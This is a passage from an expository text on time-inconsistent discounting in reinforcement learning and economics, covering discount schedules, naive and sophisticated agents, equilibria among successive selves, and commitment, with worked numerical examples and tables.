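Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves the corresponding result in continuous time. Drouhin notes that the economist H. S. Burness proved a version of it for discount factors in 1976, which received little notice. One of Drouhin's examples is an agent that values consumption more in certain seasons each year. In another, an agent of age t gives a reward at age s the weight t/s. Its discount rate falls with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting, yet the agent never changes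 its plans.

Time consistency is a weak requirement. It prevents an agent from changing its plans merely because time has passed, but a consistent agent can still be very short-sighted or ignore rewards that arrive on certain days of the week.

Drouhin also points out that Strotz let the utility of consumption vary with its date. Only the product of weight and utility matters, so the exponential form is less special than it looks. In reinforcement learning, a designer can move any factor that depends on the date from the schedule into the reward function. A reward of r with weight 1/t² is equivalent to a reward of r/(t²γ^t) with weight γ^t. But the rewritten rewards eventually grow without limit, so they do not fit a model with bounded rewards.

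Many experiments on human impatience ask people on a single day about rewards at various delays. Drouhin stresses that answers like those about $20 and $50 show a discount rate that falls with delay but do not prove inconsistency. These people might give steeply falling weights to dates in the coming weeks and still be willing to wait for the $50 when the later payments come due in three years. Experimenters can only find out by asking them again later, and Drouhin notes that few studies had done so until recently.

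### A catalogue of schedules

Lattimore and Hutter go through the common discount schedules. The table gives each schedule's effective horizon for half the remaining weight, which is the version Hutter uses in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006).

| Schedule | Weight at age k on a reward at step t | Depends only on delay | Time-consistent | Effective horizon at age k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
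| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | yes | no | H/2 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | no | yes | (m − k + 1)/2 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | yes | no | infinite |
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | yes | yes | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) |
| Power | t^(−β), with β > 1 | no | yes | about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1)·k |
| No discounting | 1 | yes | yes | infinite |

An agent with a constant horizon has the hard cut-off described in the previous section, and the cut-off moves forward one step each time the agent acts. At each step, one reward that had no weight gets full weight, which can lead the agent to put off a reward forever. Chess programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead and so have this schedule. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in such programs, presumably because waiting rarely increases the reward in a game the way it does in their example.

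With a fixed lifetime, the window ends at the same date however old the agent is. An agent that lives for 1,000 steps counts 1,000 rewards at birth and 10 at age 991. It looks less far ahead as it ages, but it keeps to its plans. At birth, it has the same weights as an agent with a constant horizon of 1,000, and the two differ only in what happens to the weights afterwards. The drawback is that the designer must know in advance how long the agent will run.

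The hyperbolic horizon is infinite because the weights have no finite sum. Raising the denominator to a power above 1 gives a finite, constant horizon, but the schedule is still sliding and inconsistent. The exponential schedule also has a constant horizon, and it is the only finite-horizon schedule in the table that is both sliding and consistent.

An agent without discounting is consistent, but it may have no best policy. In an example from Hutter, the agent receives nothing until it presses a button, and pressing at step k earns a single reward of (k−1)/k. Waiting one more step always earns slightly more, so an immortal agent that maximizes its total reward never presses and receives nothing. Shane Legg and Hutter have argued that designers could drop discounting and build any preference for early rewards into the environment, whose total reward must then be finite. Lattimore and Hutter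 find this elegant but add that an explicit discount schedule lets the designer adjust the agent's myopia directly.

### Horizons that grow with age

Under the power schedule, the effective horizon is proportional to the agent's age, by a factor of about 0.4 for β = 3, 1 for β = 2 and 3 for β = 1.5. Hutter also analyses a similar schedule with weights 1/(t(t+1)), which he calls quadratic discounting. Its horizon at age k is exactly k steps. He finds this attractive because the designer need not choose a timescale in advance, and he suggests that people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years.

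Denis's corridor shows how such an agent differs from an exponential one. If the corridor is 1,000 steps long and staying at the start earns 0.001 per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 never leaves. An agent with quadratic weights behaves the same way for 32 steps, then leaves at age 33, when its horizon has grown enough to make the walk worthwhile. It had planned from the beginning to leave at that age.

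A growing horizon also makes an agent explore more. Suppose that one slot machine always pays 0.5, while a second pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and a single try will show which. If the second machine is bad, trying it loses the agent 0.5 now, and the information is useful only later. With γ fixed at 0.99, the agent tries the second machine only if the probability that it pays is above about 1%. If the probability is 0.5%, the agent never tries it, however long it runs, and if the machine is good, the agent misses out on an extra 0.5 at every step forever.

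With quadratic weights, the same agent uses the safe machine for about 400 steps and then tries the second one. The agent eventually tries the second machine, however small the probability p that the machine pays. When p is small, the best age for trying it is roughly 2/p steps.

The same thing happens in general with bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. As Hutter notes, for every γ below 1 there are problems in which an agent that reasons perfectly from its beliefs can settle permanently on an inferior option. Its regret, the total reward it has missed by not always choosing the best option, then grows in proportion to time, whereas some algorithms keep that growth logarithmic. With quadratic weights, the regret per step falls to zero. Hutter's guarantee extends to a broad class of environments in which the agent can recover from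 its mistakes. It does not apply where exploring can do permanent damage. In those environments, an agent that eventually tries everything may be more dangerous than one that settles on an inferior option.

The power schedule has practical drawbacks. An agent with quadratic weights is extremely short-sighted at the start, since half of its total weight is on the first step. The agent also needs a reliable record of its age. If its designers reset the clock whenever they restart it, the weights slide again each time and consistency is no longer guaranteed. Most theorists still work mainly with exponential weights. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves its main results for exponential discounting and discusses other schedules in an appendix.

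### Discounted and average reward

Hutter also asks when a discounted agent is in effect measuring its average reward per step. For any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, he compares the average of the first m rewards, as m grows, with the discounted value of all rewards from age k onwards divided by their total weight, as k grows. If both converge, they have the same limit. This holds for every consistent schedule whose weights have a finite sum and never increase with time.

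Sometimes only one of the limits exists. In a sequence with one reward of 1, two of 0, three of 1, four of 0 and so on, the average reward approaches 1/2. Under exponential discounting, the value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon grows faster than the runs, so the value also approaches 1/2.

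If the runs double in length each time, the average keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3, but the discounted value still approaches 1/2 under a schedule with weights 1/(t·ln²t), whose horizon grows roughly as the square of age. Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. The converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. Power schedules satisfy both conditions, so under them the average has a limit exactly when the discounted value does.

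These equalities concern an agent's late life and do not make an exponential agent choose what is best on average. In Denis's corridor, the average reward and the late-life discounted value are both 0.001 for staying and both 1 for walking. But the agent chooses at the start, when the exponential weights discount the far end of the corridor to almost nothing.

### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown risk

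Peter Sozou showed in 1998 how uncertainty about a constant risk produces hyperbolic weights, and Said (2018) explains why in *Hyperbolic discounting*. If a promised reward may be lost at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate, it survives until time t with probability e^(−λt), which is its exponential discount weight.

Now suppose that the agent does not know λ. It thinks that low rates are more likely than high ones, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, so the density is (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ). The weight on a reward at time t is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

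∫ (1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) / (1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt)

The hyperbolic weight curve flattens because the agent averages over safe and dangerous worlds. Dangerous worlds account for most of the early losses, so a reward that survives for a long time is probably in a safe one.

When the agent reaches time s and the reward is still there, it has learned something about λ. By Bayes' rule, its new beliefs are proportional to e^(−λ/κ)·e^(−λs). This is again an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen to κ/(1+κs). Putting the new mean into the hyperbolic formula for the remaining delay t − s gives the weight

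(1 + κs) / (1 + κt)

These weights are the original ones, 1/(1+κt), multiplied by 1+κs. That factor is the same for every t, so the schedule meets the theorem's condition and the agent is time-consistent. An agent that always measures delay from the current step s uses 1/(1+κ(t−s)) instead, which does not meet the condition.

With κ = 0.01, both agents initially give a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.5. The agent that restarts its clock always uses 0.5 for that delay, while the agent that updates its beliefs uses 0.67 at time 100 and 0.91 at time 900. Both start with the same discount curve, so its shape cannot be what makes the agent that restarts its clock inconsistent.

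The economists Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), conclude that Sozou's model cannot explain why people change their minds. In their example, someone decides in February to do seven hours of tax work on April 1 rather than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, most people would rather postpone the work. In Sozou's model, the person would hope for the task to disappear, for instance because Congress repeals the tax. As weeks pass without this happening, it seems less likely, so the person should be even more determined to work on April 1. Dasgupta and Maskin trace the confusion to the term "hyperbolic discounting", which some writers use for comparisons between near and distant choices at one moment, and others for changes in a single choice as it approaches.

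Their own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a richer blackberry bush that should ripen later, and either might ripen early. At first the bird may choose the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As time passes without ripe fruit, the chance of early ripening shrinks, which lowers the value of the blackberries more than that of the raspberries, and eventually the bird does better to switch. The bird switches because it has learned that the fruit did not ripen early, so its change of mind is not time inconsistency. But if evolution gave animals a general urge to switch as rewards come close, the urge would mislead them when the timing of the rewards is unusual.

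### Noisy foresight

A perfectly patient agent can also appear to discount hyperbolically if it is bad at predicting the future. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models an agent that weights all rewards equally, whatever their delay, but has to estimate their value. It combines a noisy mental simulation of each reward with its general expectation for rewards of that type. The noisier the simulation, the more the agent relies on the general expectation.

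If such rewards have mean zero and variance σ_u², and the simulation noise has variance σ_ε²t at delay t, then the best estimate of a reward with true value u averages u/(1+αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u². The agent therefore undervalues distant rewards in an exactly hyperbolic pattern, although it has no preference for early ones. An exponential pattern would require the noise to grow exponentially with delay, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

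They illustrate this with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Avoiding it would cost 2, and hitting it will cost 4. Potholes cost 1 on average, with a variance of 1, and at this distance the noise in the driver's simulation has a variance of 9. The driver therefore gives the simulation a weight of only 1/10 and, on average, estimates the damage at 1.3. That is less than the cost of avoiding the pothole, so the driver stays on course and hits it. The mistake comes from poor eyesight rather than indifference to the future.

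Agents of this kind reverse their preferences as rewards approach, because their estimates improve. They would not pay to bind their future selves, who will be better informed. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that these agents will act more patiently when they know the subject well or have more time to think. They cite a study in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but discounted very little when the task resembled foraging.

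The theory is about people and animals, but a trained network's predictions may also be less accurate for distant rewards. If its choices fit a hyperbolic curve, it may still have learned from an exponentially discounted return with γ close to 1.

### How long a hyperbolic agent waits

Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent gives up a reward of r now for R after k steps if R/(1+κk) > r. The break-even delay is therefore

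k* = (R/r − 1)/κ

The delay therefore grows in proportion to the stakes. The table compares two agents that each discount the first step of delay by about 1%.

| Later reward to present sacrifice | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 69 | 100 |
| 10 to 1 | 229 | 900 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 687 | 99,900 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,375 | 99,999,900 |

At high stakes, this hyperbolic agent is much more patient than the exponential one, despite hyperbolic discounting's reputation for short-sightedness. It will give up any finite reward now for an endless stream of one point per step, however late the stream begins, because the discount weights on the stream sum to infinity. The exponential agent with γ = 0.99 will give up one point now for the same stream only if it begins within 458 steps.

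A sliding hyperbolic agent is even more patient when the smaller reward is still in the future. If the smaller reward r is d steps away, the agent plans to wait up to (R/r − 1)(1/κ + d) extra steps for the larger reward R. This is d·(R/r − 1) steps longer than it will accept once the smaller reward is available. For example, if κ = 0.01, R is twice r and the smaller reward is 100 steps away, the agent plans to accept an extra wait of up to 200 steps, but when the time comes it will accept only 100. It therefore makes and then abandons every plan that requires an extra wait of between 100 and 200 steps.

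For the agent that updates its beliefs about an unknown risk, the break-even delay at age s is (R/r − 1)(1/κ + s). This delay grows with age at the same rate as the sliding agent's break-even delay shrinks when a choice approaches. Both effects apply to the updating agent and cancel, so it carries out its plans.

### Two properties that only exponential discounting combines

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, describe discount schedules by two independent properties. Let D(s, t) be the weight an agent at time s gives a reward at time t, with D(s, s) = 1. A schedule is multiplicative if discounting in two stages gives the same result as discounting all at once, so that D(s, t) = D(s, u)·D(u, t) for every intermediate time u. It is time-homogeneous if D depends only on the delay t − s. Under mild conditions, only exponential schedules have both properties.

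Multiplicativity is another form of Lattimore and Hutter's condition. If D(0, t) = D(0, s)·D(s, t), then the weights at time s are the original weights multiplied by 1/D(0, s), so α = 1/D(0, s). The sliding hyperbolic schedule with κ = 1 is not multiplicative, because D(0, 2) is 1/3 while D(0, 1)·D(1, 2) is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the agent updates its beliefs about risk, D(1, 2) is 2/3 and the product is 1/3, which equals D(0, 2).

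If a schedule is multiplicative but not time-homogeneous, like power discounting or the updated hyperbolic weights, the standard method of solving decision problems, the Bellman equation, still works. But the value of a state and the best action in it depend on the date, so the agent has to treat its age as part of its situation. The Bellman equation fails if the schedule is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative, because the agent's later selves will be maximizing something else. In this case, Ko and Huh look for a policy that the successive selves would all keep to, and they have designed a training method that does not need the Bellman equation.

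They also consider schedules of the form 1/(1 + κ(s)·(t − s)), in which the agent's impatience κ(s) changes with time, and class these as having neither property. But if κ(s) falls as κ/(1+κs), the formula becomes (1+κs)/(1+κt), which is the schedule of the agent that updates on its own survival. So a hyperbolic agent can keep its plans stable if it becomes more patient with age at exactly this rate.

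## What naive and sophisticated agents do

An agent whose schedule fails the consistency condition is naive if it expects to keep to its plans, and sophisticated if it foresees that it may not. According to Tyson's *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (2007), the terms apparently come from a 1968 article by the economist Robert Pollak, although Strotz had already discussed both cases. A program that works out the best plan under its current weights at every step, but carries out only the first action, is naive in this sense, even if its designers understand the problem well.

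### An agent that postpones forever

Lattimore and Hutter use a simple environment to show how badly a naive agent can do. At each step t, the agent can either take a reward of t/(t+1) and get nothing more afterwards, or take nothing and move on to the next step. The rewards are therefore 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The agent has a constant horizon of two steps, so it gives full weight to the current reward and the next one and ignores everything later.

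At step 1, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, and decides to wait one step and take the 2/3. At step 2, the reward of 3/4 has come within its horizon, so it decides to wait one more step. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never collects a reward.

Unlike the agent in Hutter's example of the undiscounted button, which had no best plan, every self here has one. Each self carries out the first step of its plan, but the next self discards the rest. Every self would have preferred any reward within its horizon to nothing. This agent fits an older complaint, repeated by Tyson, that naive behaviour, viewed afterwards, "makes no sense from any point of view".

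Looking further ahead does not help. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the agent always plans to act 999 steps later, so it never acts. An agent with a horizon of one step takes the reward of 1/2 at once and does better than the agents with longer horizons.

An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 plans at step 1 to take the 3/4 at step 3, and does so. A sliding hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.01 plans at step 1 to act at step 10, and it also keeps to its plan, even though its discount schedule is inconsistent. The two-step agent delays forever because it gives equal weight to both rewards it can see, so even a tiny improvement justifies waiting. If it gave the second reward a weight of 0.99, it would stop by step 10, when waiting adds less than 1% to the reward.

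### How much a naive agent can lose

Lattimore and Hutter also prove a limit on the damage. They measure regret by the weights of the agent's first self, as the value of that self's best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does. For each age k, let Δ_k be the total difference between the weights at ages k and k+1:

Δ_k = |d^k_{k+1} − d^{k+1}_{k+1}| + |d^k_{k+2} − d^{k+1}_{k+2}| + …

Their continuity theorem then states that

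regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_{T−1}

where T is the first step from which all remaining rewards, even under the best policy, are worth at most ε to the first self. The reason is that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If one self has to follow the next self's favourite policy instead of its own, it loses at most Δ_k by its own weights. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 version of the theorem has an extra term for the difference between the weights at ages 1 and T, which the later version drops.

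Rescaling the weights changes the bound but not the agent's behaviour. If an exponential agent restarts its weights at 1, γ, γ² and so on at each step, every Δ_k equals 1, even though the agent never changes its plans. If it instead gives the reward at step t the weight γ^t at every age, every Δ_k is zero. A useful bound therefore requires first scaling the weights so that those of successive selves agree as closely as possible.

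The theorem implies, for example, that rounding errors in the weights do little harm. If γ = 0.99 and each self rounds its weights differently in double-precision arithmetic, the total regret is at most about 2 × 10^−12, while the return can be as large as 100. This bound does not cover errors in learned value estimates.

The theorem also applies to programs that can look only N steps ahead. Because the cut-off moves forward with each step, a consistent schedule becomes inconsistent, but the regret is at most the total weight of roughly the N steps after the first cut-off. At γ = 0.99, that is about 23 points for N = 100, 0.7 for N = 500 and 0.004 for N = 1,000. Researchers already knew that a distant cut-off does little harm to a single decision. The theorem shows that the errors also do not build up badly over many decisions.

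The bound is too loose to be useful for the agent that postpones forever. Each Δ_k is 1 and T is 3, so the bound on the regret is 2, while the actual regret is 2/3.

In other environments, an agent can lose almost as much as the theorem allows. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent whose selves ignore the current reward and give full weight to each later one up to a fixed date. At any step the agent can leave a path that gives no reward and start collecting almost one point per step, and the rewards are slightly higher the later it leaves. Each self ignores the reward it would miss by staying one more step, so it stays. If the first self gives weight to 100 steps and a small constant in the construction is set to 0.001, the theorem allows a regret of 100.002 and the agent's regret is 99.9. No general bound that uses only these differences between weights can be much tighter.

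### A game among selves

A sophisticated agent knows that it controls only its current action. Strotz suggested that it choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, but Tyson reports that Pollak soon found a flaw in Strotz's analysis. *Variance strikes back* (2025) recounts that Pollak in 1968, and Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari in 1973, developed the idea into a non-cooperative game between the agent's successive selves.

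Lattimore and Hutter extend this approach to discount schedules that change with age. The game has one player for each time step. Player k chooses only the action at step k, but judges the rewards by its own weights d^k.

In their example, self 1 gives the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. Self 2 gives the rewards at steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. Three reward sequences are possible.

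| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1, the agent can take the 4 and finish, or take the 1 and leave self 2 to choose between the middle and last sequences. A naive agent takes the 1 because it expects to get the last sequence, which self 1 values at 9. But self 2 chooses the middle sequence, which self 1 values at only 5. A sophisticated agent predicts self 2's choice, so it takes the 4, which self 1 values at 8.

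A sophisticated agent plans by backward induction. It works out what its last self would do in every situation, then what the self before that would do given the last self's choices, and so on back to the present. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium policy, meaning that no self can gain in any situation by deviating alone. If the discount schedule is consistent, all selves have the same preferences, and such a policy is worth as much to each of them as an ordinary optimal policy.

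### When there is no last self

An agent that runs forever has no last self, so we can't find an equilibrium policy by working backward from the last self's choice. Lattimore and Hutter nevertheless prove that at least one equilibrium policy exists for every discount schedule and environment their theory covers.

The proof sets all rewards after some step n to zero. This makes the game effectively finite, so backward induction finds an equilibrium. Repeating this for every n gives an infinite list of policies, one for each cut-off. Since the agent can face only finitely many situations at each step and has finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies agree on what to do at step 1. Infinitely many of those also agree on step 2, and so on. These agreed choices define a policy for the original game. If some self could gain by deviating from it, it could also gain in a game with a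 late enough cut-off, because very late rewards have almost no effect on its total. But the policies in those games are equilibria, so no self can gain by deviating.

The agent that postpones forever shows how this works. Suppose the rewards stop after step n. The self at step n takes its reward, since waiting would earn nothing. The self at step n−1 knows this and waits for the slightly larger reward. The self at step n−2 cannot see as far as step n and knows that the next self will wait, so it takes its own reward. The pattern repeats, so every second self, counting back from step n, takes its reward.

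The infinite game therefore has two equilibria. In one, the agent takes 1/2 at step 1, and in the other it takes 2/3 at step 2. Both are better than the zero that the naive agent gets. With a horizon of H steps, every H-th self acts, which gives H different equilibria.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that self 1 can choose between the two equilibria because it moves first, and that it does better to wait for the 2/3. But self 2 could reason the same way and prefer the equilibrium in which odd-numbered selves act, because it could then wait for the 3/4 at step 3. If every self picks its favourite equilibrium, the agent again postpones forever. Foresight therefore helps only if the selves agree on which equilibrium to follow.

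Lattimore and Hutter are troubled that several equilibria can exist, because different equilibria can give the agent different returns and the theory gives no rule for choosing between them. They call the question "surprisingly understudied" and see it as another reason to avoid inconsistent schedules. Asheim (1997) had already argued in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* that consistent planning requires a stricter condition than subgame perfection, and proposed one.

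### Choices that no single schedule explains

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a sophisticated agent is not always equivalent to an ordinary maximizer with some other, compromise discount schedule. In their counterexample, a random transition at step 1 takes the agent to one of two copies of the game in the table above, played one step later. The copies differ only in the middle sequence, which is 1, 3, 0 in the first copy and 1, 1, 0 in the second.

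In the first copy, the agent takes the safe 4, as before. In the second, the later self no longer has a tempting 3 to take, so it chooses the sequence 1, 1, 3. The earlier self foresees this and declines the 4. The agent thus chooses 4, 0, 0 over 1, 1, 3 in the first copy and does the reverse in the second, though it could have had either sequence in both copies if its selves had cooperated. An agent that maximizes with one fixed list of weights would rank the two sequences the same way each time, so it could make both choices only if it were indifferent between them.

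The decision changes because of an option that the agent takes in neither copy. An observer who tried to infer a discount schedule from such choices would get contradictory answers, even though the agent follows a clear rule.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* reports Pollak's observation that naive and sophisticated consumers behave identically if their utility is the logarithm of what they consume. Suppose such a consumer has 12 units of food for three days and uses quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so each later day's utility counts half as much as the current day's. Whether naive or sophisticated, the consumer eats 6 units on the first day and would like to eat 3 on each of the other days. On the second day, the consumer eats 4 and leaves 2 for the third.

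A sophisticated consumer foresees this but still eats 6 on the first day. With logarithmic utility, the second self divides whatever it receives in fixed proportions, and the first self's benefit from saving a little more does not depend on what those proportions are. An ordinary maximizer with fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would also eat 6, 4 and 2, so an observer who saw only consumption could not distinguish the three consumers.

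### One task and four Saturdays

A deadline gives backward induction a last step to start from. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses this setting to compare naive and sophisticated people. In its example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses. The person has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so missing a future film counts half as much as missing the same film today.

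| Saturday | Cost of acting now | Naive: weighted cost of waiting | Sophisticated: weighted cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday and loses 3. The naive person keeps expecting to write it the following week, because the loss seems smaller then, and ends up losing 13 on the last Saturday. The sophisticated person knows that waiting on the second Saturday would mean waiting on the third as well. That would lead to a loss of 13, discounted to 6.5, so the person writes the report on the second Saturday and loses 5. The person can safely see the film on the first Saturday because the delay will last only one week.

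Foresight makes things worse when the activity is pleasant. Suppose the person has a ticket for one of the four films, so that 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now rewards. The time-consistent person waits for the 13. The naive person also plans to wait, but on the third Saturday takes the 8, which beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees this, and so would take 5 on the second Saturday rather than wait a week for 8, which is then worth only 4. On the first Saturday, waiting therefore means getting 5 a week later, which is worth 2.5, so the sophisticated person takes the 3. The naive person gets 5 points more than the sophisticated person because of the mistaken belief that they would wait for the 13.

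A sophisticated agent can also act too early on an unpleasant task. In another example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, writing a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday brings an immediate utility loss of 3, 8 or 13 and a later gain of 12, 18 or 18. A time-consistent person writes it on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. A sophisticated person with β = 1/2 would also prefer Saturday, but knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday. On Friday, they value writing it at once at 3 and writing it on Sunday at 2.5, so they write it on Friday, which an observer might mistake for unusual patience.

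### When a small bias does great harm

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that even a very slight preference for the present can cause large losses when all periods are counted equally. Only naive people can lose this much if costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people can if rewards are immediate.

Suppose β = 0.99 and an unpleasant task carries a penalty of 1 at first, growing by 1% at each step to about 10 at the deadline on step 233. To a naive agent, the penalty for doing the task at the next step always seems to be 0.9999 times the penalty for doing it now, so it waits 232 times and incurs a penalty of about 10. A sophisticated agent would also prefer to wait one step, but not two, because the weighted penalty two steps ahead is 1.0099 times the current one. It therefore waits only if its next self will act, and, as in the postponing example, every second self acts. Here the self at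 step 233 must act because of the deadline, so the selves at odd-numbered steps act, and the agent does the task at step 1 for a penalty of 1.

Suppose the same numbers are rewards and the agent can take only one of them. The naive agent waits for the last reward until the second-last step, then takes the reward there and loses only 1%. The sophisticated agent knows that its second-last self will take the reward instead of waiting, so the self before that does the same, and so on back to the start. It therefore takes the reward of 1 at step 1 and misses one ten times as large. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players who expect betrayal in the last round betray each other from the first.

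They warn against taking these extreme results too literally. A little uncertainty about what later selves will do might stop the unravelling, and naive people might eventually learn that they procrastinate. But they suspect that neither effect is simple, since people often know that they underestimate how long projects take and still underestimate the current one.

The comparison between naive and sophisticated agents also changes when the agent has to act more than once. For example, if it must collect two of three rewards, worth 6, 11 and 21 and offered one per step, and β = 1/2, the naive agent takes the first two. The sophisticated agent skips the 6 because its later selves must then take both the 11 and the 21. If it could take only one reward, the sophisticated agent would take the 6 immediately. Sophistication alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will be more or less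 patient than a naive one.

Inconsistency can also affect ordinary choices, even if nobody offers the agent a way to bind its future self. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a sophisticated person does a task early, at a cost of 1 and for no reward, even though waiting two periods would bring a reward of 1 at no cost. The person does this to avoid the temptation of doing the task in the middle period, for a reward of 5 and a later cost of 8. Naive people can make equally bad choices because they wrongly expect to act in the middle period. No time-consistent person would choose the worse option in either case.

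O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Tyson argues that economists made sophistication their standard assumption with too little discussion of whether it suits the problems they study.

### Discount factors that change with age

In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study agents that always discount exponentially, but with a discount factor that changes over time. Suppose such an agent can choose a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With γ = 0.95 at step 0, it prefers the 110. If γ falls to 0.75 at step 1, it switches to the 100.

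Growing more patient can cause conflict too. In another of their examples, the agent can stay where it is and earn 4 per step, or go back and forth between two states and earn 0 and 10 in turn. It can also leave for good, earning 4 on the way out and 3 per step afterwards. An agent with a constant γ of 0.1 would stay, and one with a constant γ of 0.8 would go back and forth. Now suppose that the agent's first self uses a γ of 0.1 and its later selves use 0.8. If the first self stays, the next self will start going back and forth and earn nothing on its first step. The impatient first self wants to avoid this, so it leaves for good, which neither constant-γ agent would do. The later selves then get 3 per step when they could have averaged 5.

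Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists but give no practical way to find one, because their proof does not specify which policies on the infinite list the agent should follow. Gan and colleagues provide a method for discount factors that converge to a limit. As with Blackwell's theorem, the best policy changes at only finitely many values of γ. If the limit is not one of these values, all selves from some step T onwards agree on the best policy. The algorithm fixes this policy from T and finds the earlier selves' choices by backward induction. If policies tie at the limit, Gan and colleagues show that an approximate equilibrium still exists, in which no self can gain more than a chosen small amount by deviating.

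Finding an exact equilibrium can take a very long time. Gan and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if γ is constant up to step T and 0 afterwards. If T is a billion, it takes only about 30 binary digits to write down, but backward induction may have to go through all billion steps. The difficulty disappears when T is small. If γ is constant at every step, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

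Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, handle the lack of a last self differently. They assume that discounting becomes exponential beyond some long delay, on the grounds that people gradually become rational. The distant future is then an ordinary control problem, and its solution gives them an endpoint to work backward from. The assumption excludes exactly hyperbolic discounting, which does not become exponential at any delay.

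*Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) notes that mathematicians have only recently begun to extend the theory of time inconsistency to singular control, in which a controller can intervene all at once.

### What foresight is worth when the target moves

*Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) compares naive and sophisticated controllers in a linear-quadratic problem, where the system responds linearly to the controls and the costs are quadratic. The example is a government managing its debt, which fluctuates at random and tends to grow without intervention. Each intervention has a cost, and at the end the government incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the distance between the final debt and a target.

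The inconsistency comes from the target, not from discounting, because the government continually resets the target to the current level of debt. A naive government plans as if today's target will stay fixed. A sophisticated government follows an equilibrium policy that accounts for future changes in the target. A precommitted government would keep its first target and carry out its first plan to the end.

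Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo calculate the expected costs of the naive and sophisticated policies, judged by the first target. The sophisticated policy is cheaper at every positive size of the penalty, and its advantage grows with the penalty. They do not calculate the cost of precommitment, but it follows from the standard solution for a fixed target. With their other parameters and a penalty coefficient of 5, the equations give these expected costs:

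| Policy | Expected cost by the first target |
|---|---|
| Precommitted | 0.39 |
| Sophisticated | 0.84 |
| Naive | 0.88 |

The sophisticated government therefore avoids only about a tenth of the extra cost that the naive government incurs compared with the precommitted one. It knows that its successors will move the target, but it cannot stop them. As the end approaches, both governments almost stop intervening, because the debt has little time left to move away from the latest target.

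Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo also show that non-exponential discounting fits their general theory if the system's state includes the current time. But the numbers in the table apply only to this example. In Lattimore and Hutter's three-step game, the first self would get 9 with precommitment, 8 with foresight and 5 with neither, so foresight recovers three quarters of the loss.

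## When an agent would bind or rewrite its future self

A sophisticated agent with an inconsistent discount schedule knows that it will abandon some of its plans, so it may give up some reward to commit itself to them. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 at step 10 and a reward of 1.5 at step 11, under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, the agent at step 0 values the larger reward at 0.125 and the smaller one, which it expects to take, at 0.091. It would therefore give up to 0.034 units of present reward to precommit to the larger one. If it could instead give up part of the larger reward when it arrives, it would sacrifice as much as 0.41 of the 1.5, because it discounts that loss too.

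The amount of reward the agent will give up to bind itself rises to 0.05 at steps 6 and 7 as the choice approaches, then falls to zero at step 9. At step 10, the agent would give up as much as 0.25 to escape the commitment, so a commitment it can cancel is worth nothing to its earlier selves.

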